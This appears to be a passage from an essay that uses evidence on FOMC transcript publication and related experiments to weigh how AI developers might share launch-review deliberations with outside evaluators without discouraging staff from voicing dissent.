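The number of serious concerns that nobody mentions rises by half, from 8 to 12, but the chance of a hidden problem after a quiet meeting rises by only four percentage points, which a reviewer could easily miss. A reviewer who assumes that people still speak as freely as before will be too confident after every quiet meeting that there is no hidden problem.

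Unfounded objections might become rarer too. If their rate fell from 10 to 5 percent, the chance of a real concern after silence would still be about 14 percent. But an objection would be more informative, because about 67 percent of objections would be justified, up from 60 percent.

Better preparation could offset the loss. People can voice only the problems they notice, so the original 60 percent might mean that they notice 75 percent of serious concerns and speak up about 80 percent of those. If outside access led them to notice 80 percent but speak up about only half of those, they would voice 40 percent, as in the table. To get back to 60 percent, they would have to speak up about 75 percent of what they notice. The FOMC studies found signs of both effects but could not measure either on this scale.

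An evaluator can also ask people privately. If interviews revealed half of the 12 unspoken concerns and raised no false alarms, the chance of a real concern after a quiet meeting would fall from 14 to about 8 percent, which is lower than before the outside access began. But people would have to tell the evaluator what they did not tell their colleagues, and they are unlikely to do that if the company chooses whom the evaluator may interview or if they fear for their jobs.

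### Reviewing positions but not the debate

Developers could show evaluators what each participant wrote before a decision and keep the discussion itself private. Hansen and colleagues recommend a similar split for central banks. They see little harm in publishing prepared statements, since members have already done their thinking. But they see a real risk that publishing free debate would make it sterile. The Bank of England's two-day rule follows this principle.

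The FOMC evidence partly supports this option, because the signs of conformity came from the more spontaneous policy round. In the Zurich experiment, however, when votes were public and discussion was private, the discussions worked less well than the theory predicted, probably because some well-informed voters misled their partners.

FOMC votes also suggest that people who must put their names to a position may choose a safe one, even if nobody records the conversation before it. The public could always see who dissented, yet governors almost stopped dissenting after 1993.

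When debate is private, an evaluator who sees a memo raising a concern in March and unanimous approval in April also can't tell whether someone answered the concern or talked the memo's author out of it. A developer could reduce this problem by keeping an anonymous list of objections and the answers to them.

### Writing before the leader speaks

A developer could ask everyone, including the leader, to write down a view before anyone speaks, instead of letting the leader speak first, as Greenspan did in the policy round. Swank and colleagues assume in their model that members prepare their statements in advance, which has the same effect as speaking simultaneously. Nobody can copy an earlier speaker, and the best way to match the others is to be honest.

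The benefit could be large. In the earlier example of a two-member committee, agreement was much stronger evidence when both members gave their honest views than when the second always copied the first.

The FOMC's two rounds fit this idea. Newer members seem to have become more cautious in the round that followed Greenspan's proposal but not in the one before it. But the two rounds also differ in subject and in how much members prepare, so the order of speaking may not be the reason. The FOMC never tried the alternative, so its transcripts cannot show how well it would have worked.

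Written views would help less if people agreed on them beforehand, as the model by Swank and colleagues predicts. Asking for the views soon after people receive the evidence would leave them less time to agree.

The company would still need a discussion afterwards, because people who only submit prepared texts cannot respond to each other. A second round of written views would show whether the discussion changed anyone's mind. Evaluators should perhaps see only the totals, because people may refuse to change their minds if an evaluator can compare their first and second answers. Many poorly informed voters in Zurich refused to change theirs when an observer was watching.

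### Naming people later

An evaluator could receive the arguments immediately and learn who made them only after a delay. The FOMC's minutes and the European Central Bank's accounts already report arguments within weeks of a meeting without naming most speakers. With this arrangement, the evaluator could check whether the company had answered a serious objection, without forming an opinion of the person who raised it.

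The FOMC evidence doesn't show how long the delay should be. Members changed how they spoke even though publication was five years away. With the same discount factor as before, a two-year delay would reduce the reputational incentive by only 19 percent, and it would reduce the incentive to prepare and the pressure to conform equally.

Delaying disclosure also helps, in Prat's theory, because people have less reason to distort their advice when readers are more likely to know how the decision turned out. Some consequences of a launch may be visible within months, but readers would still struggle to judge warnings about rare disasters. Warsh raised the same problem about financial stability.

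Delaying a transcript's release protects speakers only from readers who do not already know who said what. In a team of five, an evaluator may recognise the only biological weapons specialist from the subject of an objection. A manager who attended the meeting already knows who objected, so a delay does not prevent that manager from retaliating.

### Protecting dissent

A developer could give every participant the right to send an unedited objection to the board and the evaluator, and promise not to punish anyone for using it. Сизов reports that METR has a similar right at Anthropic to say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

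The FOMC's experience suggests that protecting people's jobs is not enough to keep them raising objections. Its members had long terms and a formal right to dissent, and they still objected less after 1993. Howes and colleagues found that dissenters had less influence at later meetings. A rule against dismissal would not stop colleagues from taking an objector less seriously or leaving them out of the next discussion.

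Independence from the leader may encourage dissent more than job security does. A governor's full term is almost three times as long as a president's, yet presidents cast nearly all the dissenting votes after 1993. Presidents owe their posts to their own banks' directors, while governors work alongside the chair. The two groups also tend to hold different views on inflation, so this comparison is only suggestive. Even among the presidents, newer ones became more cautious relative to longer-serving ones.

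For an AI developer, this would mean giving at least one seat in a launch review to someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the people who want to launch. That reviewer would still need access to the evidence, which a company can withhold more easily than the Fed could withhold economic data from a Reserve Bank president with a research staff.

Clear rules about contact with evaluators would be simpler to introduce. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss Korbak and colleagues, written rules would help employees know which conversations are safe. The rules should explicitly cover contact with private organisations such as METR.

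### When reviewers cannot agree

The default when a group disagrees could matter as much as what evaluators see. In Zurich, where a group kept the status quo unless both voters wanted to change it, groups that discussed in public made fewer wrong changes than those that discussed in secret, but missed more correct ones.

A missed change leads to a dangerous launch if the developer launches unless reviewers agree to stop, and to an unnecessary delay if it waits until reviewers agree to launch. Two students guessing the colour of a jar are very different from a launch committee. But if outside readers do make people reluctant to press for a change, a developer that fears a dangerous launch more than a delay should require reviewers to agree before it launches.

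### Testing the predictions inside a company

Developers could test these predictions by giving evaluators access to randomly chosen teams' reviews before the other teams'. Comparing how the two groups' reviews changed would be a difference-in-differences test like Hansen and colleagues', but with less doubt about whether other changes explained the result.

Such a test would need about 390 stated positions from before the change and 390 from after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in objections as large as the one among FOMC voters, from 14.8 to 8.4 percent of positions. A ten-person panel would need 39 reviews in each period, and more if the same people tend to object each time. A company that launches a few major models a year would have to include smaller decisions, such as whether staff may use a new model internally.

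Measuring the period before access is harder still. If a company starts recording meetings to get a baseline, its staff know that someone may listen, so the recordings won't show how they speak without an audience. The Fed had a candid baseline only because its members did not know about the transcripts, and no employer should imitate that secrecy. Anonymous polls before and after each meeting would avoid most of this problem. They could show how many people had doubts, how many voiced them and how many changed their minds, without recording what anyone said.
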